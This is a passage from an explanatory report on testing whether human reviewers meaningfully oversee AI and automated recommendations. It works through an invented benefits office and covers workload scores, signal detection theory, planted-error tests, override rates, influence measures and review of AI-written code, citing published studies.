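That research also covers people who have too little to do. A well-known curve shaped like an upside-down U shows performance falling when workload is very high or very low. The curve comes from 1908 work on arousal, and later researchers substituted workload for arousal. Hart notes that the evidence for a steep drop comes only from the high end, and she tested the low end with a long simulated mission in which people supervised several unmanned vehicles.

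Her participants kept themselves busier than the mission required, but they were still distracted most of the time, and their attention declined over the hours. Low workload did not necessarily make them perform worse, since they did better in some respects and worse in others than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload. Those who kept their attention on the task did better, particularly at tracking targets. The upside-down U is therefore too simple, but the results don't show that quiet jobs are safe, because performance depended on whether people found a way to stay attentive.

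The more specific problem is maintaining vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens. Hart cites two studies of air traffic monitoring in which people became slower to spot conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours. She also cites a finding that a high percentage of American controllers' errors of planning or attention occurred when traffic was simple. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often traffic is simple.

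Even a busy benefits reviewer can face this problem. Reading 100 summaries a day takes up 70% of the time available for review, but only about five of the recommendations are wrong, or one for every 72 minutes of that time. The reviewer therefore has to stay alert for a rare event while reading. Cutting the caseload would not make errors any less rare, and might make the day duller. An office that finds moderate utilisation should still compare how well reviewers catch errors in their first and last hours, and could try shorter sessions or alternate reviews with other work.

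### Interpreting a workload score

No agreed threshold separates a manageable workload from an excessive one. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of remote supervision of automated vehicles, notes that estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise still range from 2 to 12 after two decades of research. It attributes much of the disagreement to earlier studies that combined watching the vehicles with intervening in them. In the new experiment, 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated vehicles without intervening. Coventry University, where the research took place, reports that five were enough for efficient operation without overwhelming the person. Because estimates vary this much even for comparable vehicles, a single limit is unlikely to suit benefits claims, loan applications and medical images.

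TLX scores have no natural cutoff either. NASA's manual tells participants that there are no effective "rulers" for workload because each person experiences it individually. A reviewer's score of 63 is more informative when compared with the same reviewer's score for a day with 40 files than with a score from another workplace.

Self-reports can also fail to match how well people actually performed. The manual acknowledges that some people assume their workload must have been low if they did well. The performance scale makes this worse because it asks people how successful they think they were. Reviewers in the benefits office seldom learn which errors they missed, so a reviewer who misses nearly all of them may sincerely report good performance, which lowers the workload score. Self-reports of control, such as those in the triage experiment, have a similar weakness.

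Suppose a colleague of the reviewer in the TLX example has stopped opening the files and approves whatever appears. This colleague rates time pressure at 20, mental demand at 15, effort and performance at 10 each, frustration at 25 and physical demand at 5. With the same weights, the colleague's score is about 16, compared with 63 for the reviewer who tries to read the files. A manager who rewarded low scores would therefore reward the colleague who doesn't open them.

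Reviewers need spare capacity to exercise control, but having it does not show that they use it on the files. The office can learn more by comparing the workload of a proper review with the workload its reviewers report. If reading the files would take 175% of the available time and nobody feels rushed, reviewers are almost certainly leaving files unread. If a proper review would take only 50% of the available time and reviewers still report heavy demands, the office should look for work it left out of the calculation, such as dealing with confusing rules, a slow system or phone calls from claimants.

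## Planted errors: whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations is to give them some that the office knows are wrong and count how many they reject. Review times and workload can show that reviewers leave files unread, but not how many wrong recommendations get through as a result.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. With a checklist, an auditor can confirm that there is a stop button and a training course without learning whether anyone notices errors. Testing provides evidence of whether they do, but it requires people who know how to run experiments, the results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat it. The paper suggests adding a test where a checklist leaves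 doubt. The invented benefits office is a good candidate because its reviewers have an override button and the authority to use it, yet close a typical file in 40 seconds.

The detection rate is easy to misread on its own. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all the errors but also overturn every correct recommendation, so the office also needs a count of false overrides and a way to interpret the two figures together.

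### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The signal is an error in the system's output, and the overseer either objects to the output or lets it pass.

Suppose experienced staff in the benefits office recheck the month's 240 overrides without knowing what the system recommended or what the reviewer decided, and find that 180 were right. With 1,200 of the 24,000 recommendations wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

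| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 180 hits | 1,020 misses | 1,200 |
| Recommendation is right | 60 false alarms | 22,740 correct approvals | 22,800 |

The hit rate, *H*, is the detection rate, which is 15% (180 ÷ 1,200). The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overrode, which is 0.26% (60 ÷ 22,800).

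The theory assumes that every file gives the reviewer some impression of how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. A hospital letter that excuses a missed appointment strongly suggests an error, while an odd date suggests one only weakly. Right recommendations sometimes look suspicious too, so the impressions from right and wrong recommendations overlap. In the simplest version, each set of impressions forms a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread. The reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds some threshold.

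Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero for a reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The other number, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the reviewer's threshold. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative *c* means the reviewer objects readily.

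*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. It is zero for 50% and negative for smaller percentages. In the benefits office, *z*(15%) is −1.036 and *z*(0.26%), calculated from the unrounded rate, is −2.790.

*d′* = −1.036 + 2.790 ≈ 1.75

*c* = −½ × (−1.036 − 2.790) ≈ 1.91

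The reviewers can partly tell good recommendations from bad ones, but they catch only 15% of the errors because they hardly ever object. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold (*c* = 0), they would catch about 81%. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 1,200 to 1,080, since 1,020 errors get through and the reviewers add 60 of their own.

### Why more objections may not help

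The obvious remedy is to tell reviewers to object more often. The theory makes it possible to estimate the result.

| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) | Errors caught, of 1,200 | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1.91 (at present) | 180 | 60 | 1,080 |
| 1.75 | 1.68 | 250 | 120 | 1,070 |
| 1.75 | 1.00 | 540 | 690 | 1,350 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 970 | 4,340 | 4,570 |
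| 3.00 | 0.98 | 840 | 150 | 510 |

Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate overturns many right decisions. If *p* is the share of wrong recommendations, the threshold that leaves the fewest wrong decisions is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ *d′*

For the benefits office, this threshold is ln(19) ÷ 1.75, or 1.68. Adopting it would prevent only about ten more wrong decisions a month than the present threshold, while raising reviewers' sensitivity to 3 would prevent more than 500. The office should therefore give reviewers the time and information to recognise errors before it urges them to object.

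This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly stopping someone's income does far more harm than wrongly paying a claim, the office may reasonably want a lower threshold for overriding refusals and accept more false overrides in those cases. The estimates also depend on the assumed bell curves, particularly in the rows furthest from the current threshold.

A high *c* can result from reviewers approving files unread, as well as from reviewers seeing errors and keeping quiet. A reviewer who read 15% of the files, caught every error in them and approved the rest unread would also have a detection rate of 15%. The log of opened documents helps distinguish these explanations.

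Reviewers' sensitivity to errors depends on how the task is set up as well as on the reviewers themselves. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. What participants learned before the task and how the screen presented the information both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

### Rare errors

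The formula for the best threshold also helps explain why people tend to miss rare errors. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest wrong decisions would rise from 1.68 to 2.62. A reviewer with the same sensitivity who adopted that threshold would catch about 4% of the errors instead of 21%.

People behave somewhat as if they calculated thresholds. In laboratory searches of baggage X-rays, they miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare, largely because they become less willing to report one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on medical consultations, warns that automation bias can increase with a model's accuracy. An office that buys a better system should therefore repeat its test, because the detection rate may fall even if the reviewers and their instructions stay the same.

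### How to plant errors

Airport security uses a version of this test called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and after the screener responds, a message reveals that the weapon was not real. This works because the picture looks like any other image on the screen and no passenger is accused of anything. An office that plants errors in case files similarly needs the files to look like any others and to have no consequences for real people.

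The ICO's guidance page *Human review* lists a similar method, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The benefits office should document these before it plants any errors.

**Choosing the errors.** The best planted errors copy mistakes the system has made, which the office can find in successful appeals, complaints and earlier rechecks. Staff can take a closed file, change the names and dates, and attach the wrong recommendation. Two experienced people should independently decide the right answer, and the office should drop any file on which they differ. The set should include errors that look convincing, such as a recommendation that cites a real document but misstates its contents.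 If every planted error is a refusal for a claimant who is plainly eligible, the detection rate will overstate how well reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

Some discriminatory errors can be planted in a single file. For example, the system might refuse a claim because it treats a foreign medical certificate as missing, even though the rules accept such certificates. Other discriminatory errors appear only in totals, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot catch them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. With ten candidates of each sex, that gap is one person. The rates are numerical evidence of unfairness, but the paper points out that the overseer or a supervisor will often have to judge whether the result really is unfair. It is also unclear whether the employer's overseer has to follow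 the supplier's definition of fairness.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker likewise conclude that anyone who tests for unfairness has to choose a standard first. Once it has chosen one, the benefits office could plant a gap of a defined size in a monthly report and see whether the person who monitors the totals notices. To find out whether the reviewers themselves treat groups differently, it could give different reviewers copies of one file with a wrong refusal, changing only the claimant's apparent origin, and compare detection rates.

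Reviewers should not be able to tell planted files from real ones. Planted files should arrive through the normal queue, at all hours of the shift, with ordinary reference numbers. The invented claimant must also appear in the other databases that reviewers use, or the most conscientious reviewers will be the first to recognise the test. Someone must be ready to answer if a reviewer asks the claimant for a missing document. The office should tell staff that it runs such tests and how it will use the results, but not which files are planted.

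A hidden marker should prevent any decision on a planted file from triggering a letter, a payment or an entry in someone's record. The office should check that the marker works on a few files before the test starts. Claims from fictional claimants are safer to use than live ones. If the office has to use a live claim, it should work out the right decision beforehand and make sure the test does not delay that decision.

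A reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation for a bad reason. The ICO expects organisations to log the reasons for overrides, and they can use these logs to separate reviewers who found the planted error from those who objected for unrelated reasons. They should also decide in advance how to score a request for more information. It should count as at least a partial success if it concerns the planted error, but not if it is a routine request for another form.

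### How many errors to plant

If reviewers catch 15 of 100 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%. This rules out a detection rate of 50%, but a test of this size can't show that a new screen has raised the rate from 15% to 20%. With 400 planted errors and 60 caught, the interval narrows to between 12% and 19%.

Reviewing 100 files takes one of the 240 days that the 12 reviewers work in total each month. Most of the effort goes into preparing the files.

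These numbers are too small to judge individual reviewers. Each reviewer would see about eight of the 100 errors, and someone who normally catches 30% would miss all eight about 6% of the time. Among 12 such reviewers, there is roughly an even chance that at least one would catch nothing. The formula for *d′* also cannot be used when someone catches none or all of the errors, because *z* is then infinite. A common correction counts zero as half an error, so that none out of eight becomes 6%, but the resulting estimate is still imprecise. The office can pool a reviewer's results over several months if it wants to offer training, but it should not discipline anyone based on eight files.

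Rechecking the overrides from ordinary work is a much more efficient way to measure false overrides than planting correct recommendations. At a rate of 0.26%, the office would have to plant almost 400 correct recommendations to expect one false override.

The office should also give the same planted errors to reviewers in the careful trial described earlier, who have no queue or target. If they catch 70 of 100 and their colleagues catch 15, the errors are visible and working conditions are a likely cause of the gap. If careful reviewers catch only 20, more time will not help much. To find out why reviewers miss errors, the office can check the three preconditions for successful monitoring that Gaube and colleagues identify: the relevant information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The remedy will differ depending on whether a reviewer missed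 an error because the hospital letter was not in the file, because it was on a page they did not open, or because they did not know that it excused the missed appointment.

### Blind re-review

An office can instead look for real errors by giving a sample of all finished files the blind second review suggested earlier for unusually fast approvals. This avoids fake files and could also provide an estimate of the number of wrong recommendations, which the example of the invented office assumes.

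The office should sample approvals and overrides separately, since a random sample would contain few overrides. Suppose it rechecks all 240 overrides and 2,000 of the 23,760 approvals, and finds that 180 of the overrides were right and 86 of the approvals were wrong. At that rate, reviewers missed about 1,020 errors across all approvals. Adding the 180 they caught gives about 1,200 wrong recommendations and a detection rate of 15%.

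This takes much more work than planting errors. At the minimum of 6.7 minutes a file, the 2,000 approvals alone would take 223 hours, or 37 working days of six hours each. The second reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly disagreed with 3% of the correct approvals, they would report almost 60 errors that did not exist, on top of the 86 real ones. A third person should therefore settle every disagreement, also without knowing who decided what.

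Blind re-review is also weak at detecting rare, serious failures. *First, do NOHARM* points out that checking samples cannot systematically detect them. An error that left a family without any income but affected only one file in 10,000 would probably not appear in a sample of 2,000. The office can plant that error as often as it likes, but only if somebody has thought of it.

### What happened when professionals received wrong advice

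The experiment closest to the benefits office comes from Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food assistance. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions were wrong. Between 53% and 100% of the suggestions were right, depending on the group.

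Caseworkers in the control group, who saw no chatbot suggestions, answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% right) answered 57% correctly, and those with the most accurate (96% to 100% right) answered 76% correctly. But on the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds. Many of the caseworkers who followed a wrong suggestion on these questions would probably have answered correctly without it.

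Caseworkers also often rejected correct suggestions. Those with the most accurate chatbots got 24% of the questions wrong, although at most 4% of the suggestions they saw were wrong, so they must have rejected a correct suggestion on about a fifth of the questions.

The caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims, and Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up. Only 63% passed an attention check. The main analysis included those who failed, because distraction is part of the job, and excluding them gave similar results.

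Doctors resisted wrong advice more often, but not when it seemed well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors kept the right answer in 64.6% of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

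Physicians also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. When they thought none did, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the ratings at random, so a physician whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. The difference is still large enough to justify planting some errors with convincing references.

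Explanations may not be enough for reviewers to catch wrong recommendations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomised study that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A trial in lung pathology had a more reassuring result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. This suggests that people do not always adopt most of an AI's errors when those errors are rare. The figure is not directly comparable with the dermatology result, which includes only decisions where the physician had started with the right answer. Detection varies so much between tasks that the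 benefits office cannot use a rate from any of these studies as an estimate of its own.

### Whether planting errors changes the result

Planting errors raises the error rate, which could make reviewers more alert than usual. This effect should be small in the benefits office, where adding 100 wrong recommendations to 24,000 files raises the error rate from 5% to 5.4%. In an office with 24 genuine errors a month, adding 100 would make errors about five times as common, and the test would probably overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch. Such an office should plant a few errors each month over a long period.

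Knowing about the test may change reviewers' behaviour more than the extra errors do. Reviewers who expect planted errors may read more carefully for a few weeks, or they may start to reject anything unusual, which would show up as a rise in false overrides. The simplest solution is to make the test permanent, so that reviewers are tested under their normal working conditions. The detection rate would then apply to the office only while the planting continues.

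The objection that planted errors may not resemble real failures is harder to answer. Staff can plant only errors they can imagine or have already found, but the errors nobody has noticed matter most. Successful appeals are also a biased source, since many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. Blind re-review provides a check. If reviewers catch 45% of planted errors but re-review estimates that they catch only 15% of real errors, the planted ones are probably too easy.

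### Decisions without a known answer

Planted errors can test reviewers only on questions that have a right answer, but a person is often involved because the decision doesn't have one. Suppose a benefits reviewer may waive a repayment in cases of hardship. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a family qualifies without either being wrong. The office can plant a recommendation that overlooks the family's rent, but the detection rate won't measure how reviewers weigh the rent against other considerations.

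Human involvement also has purposes other than catching errors. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues includes a legal scholar's list of possible aims, among them human agency, autonomy and accountability as well as reducing risk. A claimant may want a person to consider the case and answer for the result even if a machine would have reached the same decision. A reviewer can arguably provide that by thinking hard about a file, even if they miss a well-hidden error, but not by learning to spot the errors the office usually plants and approving everything else.

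## Overrides and influence: whether the reviewer changes outcomes

An office can calculate its override rate from its logs, without planting errors or rechecking files. But the rate depends on both how often the system is wrong and how well reviewers do their work, and the logs contain only the combined result.

### Two offices with the same log

Suppose a neighbouring office also closes 24,000 files a month, in a median of 40 seconds each, with 240 overrides. Its system is better, and only 1% of its recommendations are wrong.

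| | Benefits office | Neighbouring office |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Overrides | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1,200 | 240 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 180 | 190 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 60 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 15% | 79% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 1,080 | 100 |

The logs contain only the data in the first two rows, so an auditor comparing the logs would find no difference between the offices. But the neighbouring office's reviewers catch most of the errors, while the benefits office's reviewers miss most of them.

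The difference between the two offices is in their approvals, of which 4.3% are wrong in the benefits office and 0.2% in the neighbouring one. Their overrides are correct at similar rates, 75% and 79% respectively. An office that rechecks only its overrides, perhaps because there are so few of them, will not find out how many of its approvals are wrong.

Reviewers in the neighbouring office cannot read 1,500 words in 40 seconds either, so they probably catch errors because the system's mistakes tend to appear on the first page. If a software update moved the mistakes to page four, the detection rate could drop sharply while review times stayed the same. The override rate would fall, and managers might conclude that the system had improved.

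The override rate is more useful alongside an estimate of how many recommendations are wrong. Dividing the number of overrides by the estimated number of wrong recommendations gives an upper limit on the detection rate, which is 20% in the benefits office (240 ÷ 1,200). A reviewer there who handles 2,000 files in a month without an override has accepted about 100 wrong recommendations.

An office should also define what counts as an override. If its software counts every edit to a draft letter, a reviewer who only corrects punctuation will appear to exercise a lot of control. The override rate should include only changes to the outcome, such as whether to pay or how much.

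### Why Polish clerks rarely said no

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, about the same rate as in the invented office.

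AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mostly to a lack of time, and also to clerks' fear of trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The warnings in their handbook and training, described earlier, can only have added to that fear. Agreement with the system does not explain the rate well, because in an official evaluation 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

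The rate may also understate the clerks' influence. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found from interviews, documents and statistics that staff sometimes worked around the system without openly correcting it. For example, clerks had to choose one of 22 options to record a jobseeker's answer about the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option, and the log would have recorded the result as accepted. An auditor who suspects such workarounds should check whether staff change their entries just before the system calculates a recommendation.

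Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the system used, and the government then abolished it. The court's objection did not concern the clerks, so the ruling does not settle whether overriding 1% of results amounted to human control.

### Recording the reviewer's answer first

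A before-and-after design shows what the reviewer would have decided without the recommendation. The reviewer reads the file and enters a decision, which the software locks before showing the recommendation. The reviewer can then keep that decision or enter a different one.

Researchers already favour recording a person's judgement before and after they see AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them did this. But 20 of the 22 studied novices, so the results may not apply to experienced reviewers, such as people who have decided benefits claims for ten years. The experiments also used such varied measures that their results are hard to compare.

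The benefits office could try the design on 400 past files with known right answers. At the minimum of 6.7 minutes a file, this would take reviewers about 45 hours. The office would make the recommendations wrong in 100 of the files, to get enough errors to analyse. The results might look like this.

| Recommendation | First judgement | Final decision | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 240 |
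| Right | Wrong | Right | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

In two other possible patterns, a reviewer abandons an answer that the recommendation has just confirmed. These should be rare, and the example omits them.

Reviewers agreed with the system in the end on 357 files, or 89%. They had already agreed on 270 of those before they saw the recommendation, so it changed their decision on only 87. Of those changes, 45 replaced a wrong decision with a right one and 42 did the reverse. The number of right decisions rose from 310 to 313, so the recommendations had a large influence on the reviewers but almost no effect on their accuracy.

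### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for results like these. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgements that good advice corrects. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgements that survive bad advice. Following the formulas in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the office would calculate

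relative AI reliance = 45 ÷ (45 + 15) = 75%

relative self-reliance = 28 ÷ (28 + 42) = 40%

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. A reviewer who always adopts the recommendation scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who ignores every recommendation scores the reverse. The office should report the two figures separately, because an average would give both reviewers 50%.

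*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations affected the two kinds of error differently. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, a mistake an office could make if it looked only at the overall rate.

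Relative self-reliance differs from the detection rate because it leaves out the files that reviewers would have got wrong anyway. In the example, reviewers catch 28 of 100 wrong recommendations, a detection rate of 28%. On 30 of the other 72 files, they had already reached the same wrong answer alone. On the remaining 42, they had the right answer but changed it after seeing the recommendation. The office should probably train reviewers in the rules to address the first group, and reduce the influence of the recommendation to address the second.

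The totals from such a trial do not apply to ordinary work, where far fewer recommendations are wrong. If the two rates stayed the same and only 5% of the 400 recommendations were wrong, the system would correct about 57 judgements and spoil about eight. The rates may change, though, because people behave differently when errors are rare. They are also imprecise. The 40% is based on only 70 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 52%.

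Asking for a first judgement can also change the outcome. Reviewers may defend the answer they have committed to, or they may think harder than usual. The office is then measuring a better process than the one it normally uses. If it likes the results, it could adopt the process permanently for at least some claims. It would then have to watch for reviewers who enter a quick guess and then adopt the recommendation. It could identify them by the very short time they take to enter a first judgement.

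The office can avoid this problem by giving different reviewers the same file with opposite recommendations, so that nobody has to commit to an answer first. If 18 of 20 reviewers refuse a claim when the system recommends refusal, and only six of 20 do when it recommends payment, changing the recommendation from payment to refusal raised the refusal rate from 30% to 90%. This comes close to the question raised in SCHUFA, whether a different recommendation would have changed the decision, but it measures the effect on a group and cannot show which reviewers were swayed.

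### Measures of influence

Two groups can agree with a system equally often even if it influences one far more than the other. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), developed measures to detect such differences and applied them to four medical experiments. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. The clearest comparison is between orthopaedists looking for fractures in X-rays and radiologists looking for knee injuries in MRI scans.

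| | X-rays | MRI scans |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 72% | 71% |
| Diagnoses changed after the advice | 24% | 6% |
| Influence index | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 0.20 | 6.94 |

The *influence index* is agreement with the AI after the advice minus agreement before it, both adjusted for chance agreement. The radiologists scored zero because they agreed with the AI about as often before they saw its advice as afterwards. In the benefits office's trial, if half the recommendations are refusals, unrelated answers would match them half the time. Agreement adjusted for chance then rises from 0.35 to about 0.79, for an index of 0.44. The recommendations influence these reviewers more than the AI influenced either group of doctors.

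*Self-anchoring bias* compares how often people wrongly stick to their own answer with how often good advice corrects them. A value above 1 means that they stick to it more often. The radiologists' 6.94 shows that they mostly rejected advice that would have helped them. A matching measure of *automation bias* compares how often bad advice misleads people with how often they resist it. It was well below 1 in all four experiments, but in the benefits office it would be

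(42 ÷ 358) ÷ (28 ÷ 372) ≈ 1.56

so the reviewers give in to bad advice more often than they resist it. Campagner and colleagues prefer this ratio to relative self-reliance partly because it uses the whole sample, here 400 files. That advantage is doubtful, because only the same 70 decisions show how reviewers respond when bad advice contradicts a right judgement.

Their most ambitious measure, *appropriate influence*, tests whether people rely on advice appropriately more often than chance would explain. It also includes changes in confidence. If a clinician and the AI are both right, the advice counts as helpful only if the clinician becomes more confident. The result was negative in three of the four experiments, including the X-ray experiment, where the odds of a correct diagnosis doubled after the advice.

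The scoring may explain this odd result. The calculation of chance assumes that confidence always changes and is equally likely to rise or fall, but many clinicians' confidence probably stayed the same. An expert who is already certain cannot become more confident, so she gets no credit for a correct diagnosis that the AI confirms. The benefits office would do better to use the influence index with the two reliance rates, which are easier to explain to a court or a works council.

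Some of the medical experiments were also small. The X-ray results come from seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so they are more useful as an illustration of the measures than as evidence of how orthopaedists use AI.

### The reviewer's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approached the problem from information theory. They wanted to know how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the person and cannot be predicted from the machine. They call this the person's comparative causal responsibility, and when a person makes the final decision after seeing a machine's classification, the formula is

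share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the person's decision and *Y* is the machine's recommendation. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the recommendation, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The share is zero if the reviewer always follows the recommendation, since no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the decisions have no connection with the recommendations.

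Suppose half of the recommendations in the benefits office are refusals, and reviewers override 1% of the refusals and 1% of the approvals. *H*(*X*) is then one bit, and

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = −0.01 × log₂(0.01) − 0.99 × log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.08

The reviewers' share is 8%. The neighbouring office's share is also 8% if its recommendations and overrides are divided in the same way, because the formula uses only recommendations and decisions. The formula does not measure whether an override is good or bad, so a reviewer who tossed a coin for every claim would have a share of 100%.

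Perfect reviewers would override 5% of recommendations in the benefits office and have a share of about 29%. In the neighbouring office, their share would be only 8%. Even a perfect reviewer changes less when the system is better.

Douer and Meyer show that this holds more generally. They modelled a person and a machine that each distinguish targets from non-targets with a given sensitivity (*d′*), and assumed that the person combines both sources of information optimally. The person's share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as high. The person still has the final say in every case but has little reason to overrule the machine.

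Trying harder does little to change a reviewer's share of responsibility for the outcome unless it makes them better at the task. A reviewer who is much less accurate than the system can always increase their share by disagreeing more often, but most of the additional disagreements will be mistakes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a similar result from two laboratory experiments. The model generally predicted participants' actual share well, but those who were poor at the task and had a much better system relied on it too little, so their share was larger than it should have been.

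Douer and Meyer conclude from these results that general policies of keeping a person in the loop are misleading. That conclusion is too strong for the benefits office, because the share is an average over all cases. The neighbouring reviewers' share is 8%, yet they spared 190 people a wrong decision. Like the override rate, the share also does not reflect the work of a reviewer who studies a file and agrees with the system.

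The model also assumes that the person knows how good the machine is, that both have stable abilities, and that they draw on unrelated information. In the benefits office, the reviewer and the system use the same file, which probably leaves the reviewer with even less to add. The model is therefore most useful before an office buys a system, for considering what information its reviewers will have that the system lacks. A reviewer who can telephone the claimant is more likely to change the outcome for good reason than one who rereads the same 1,500 words.

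Reviewers can also contribute different values. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the person's share was below 10% when the machine was three times as sensitive. That share rose to between 40% and 50% when the person's threshold for acting differed from the machine's by a factor of more than ten. A reviewer who considers wrongful refusals far worse than the system's designers did will sensibly overturn many of its refusals, even if the system judges the facts better.

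### Approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing mistakes. The person responsible may have to approve individual steps or only the finished work. In software companies, finished work is usually submitted as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they become part of the program.

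He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

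| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have handled the extra work mainly by approving more pull requests without comment. Like the click in the benefits office, a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer considered the work carefully. Comments are better evidence of engagement, although a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little reason to write one.

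The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. Even if the code was as good as before, that would not show that people controlled it, because the automated reviews may have caught the errors or the AI may have made few.

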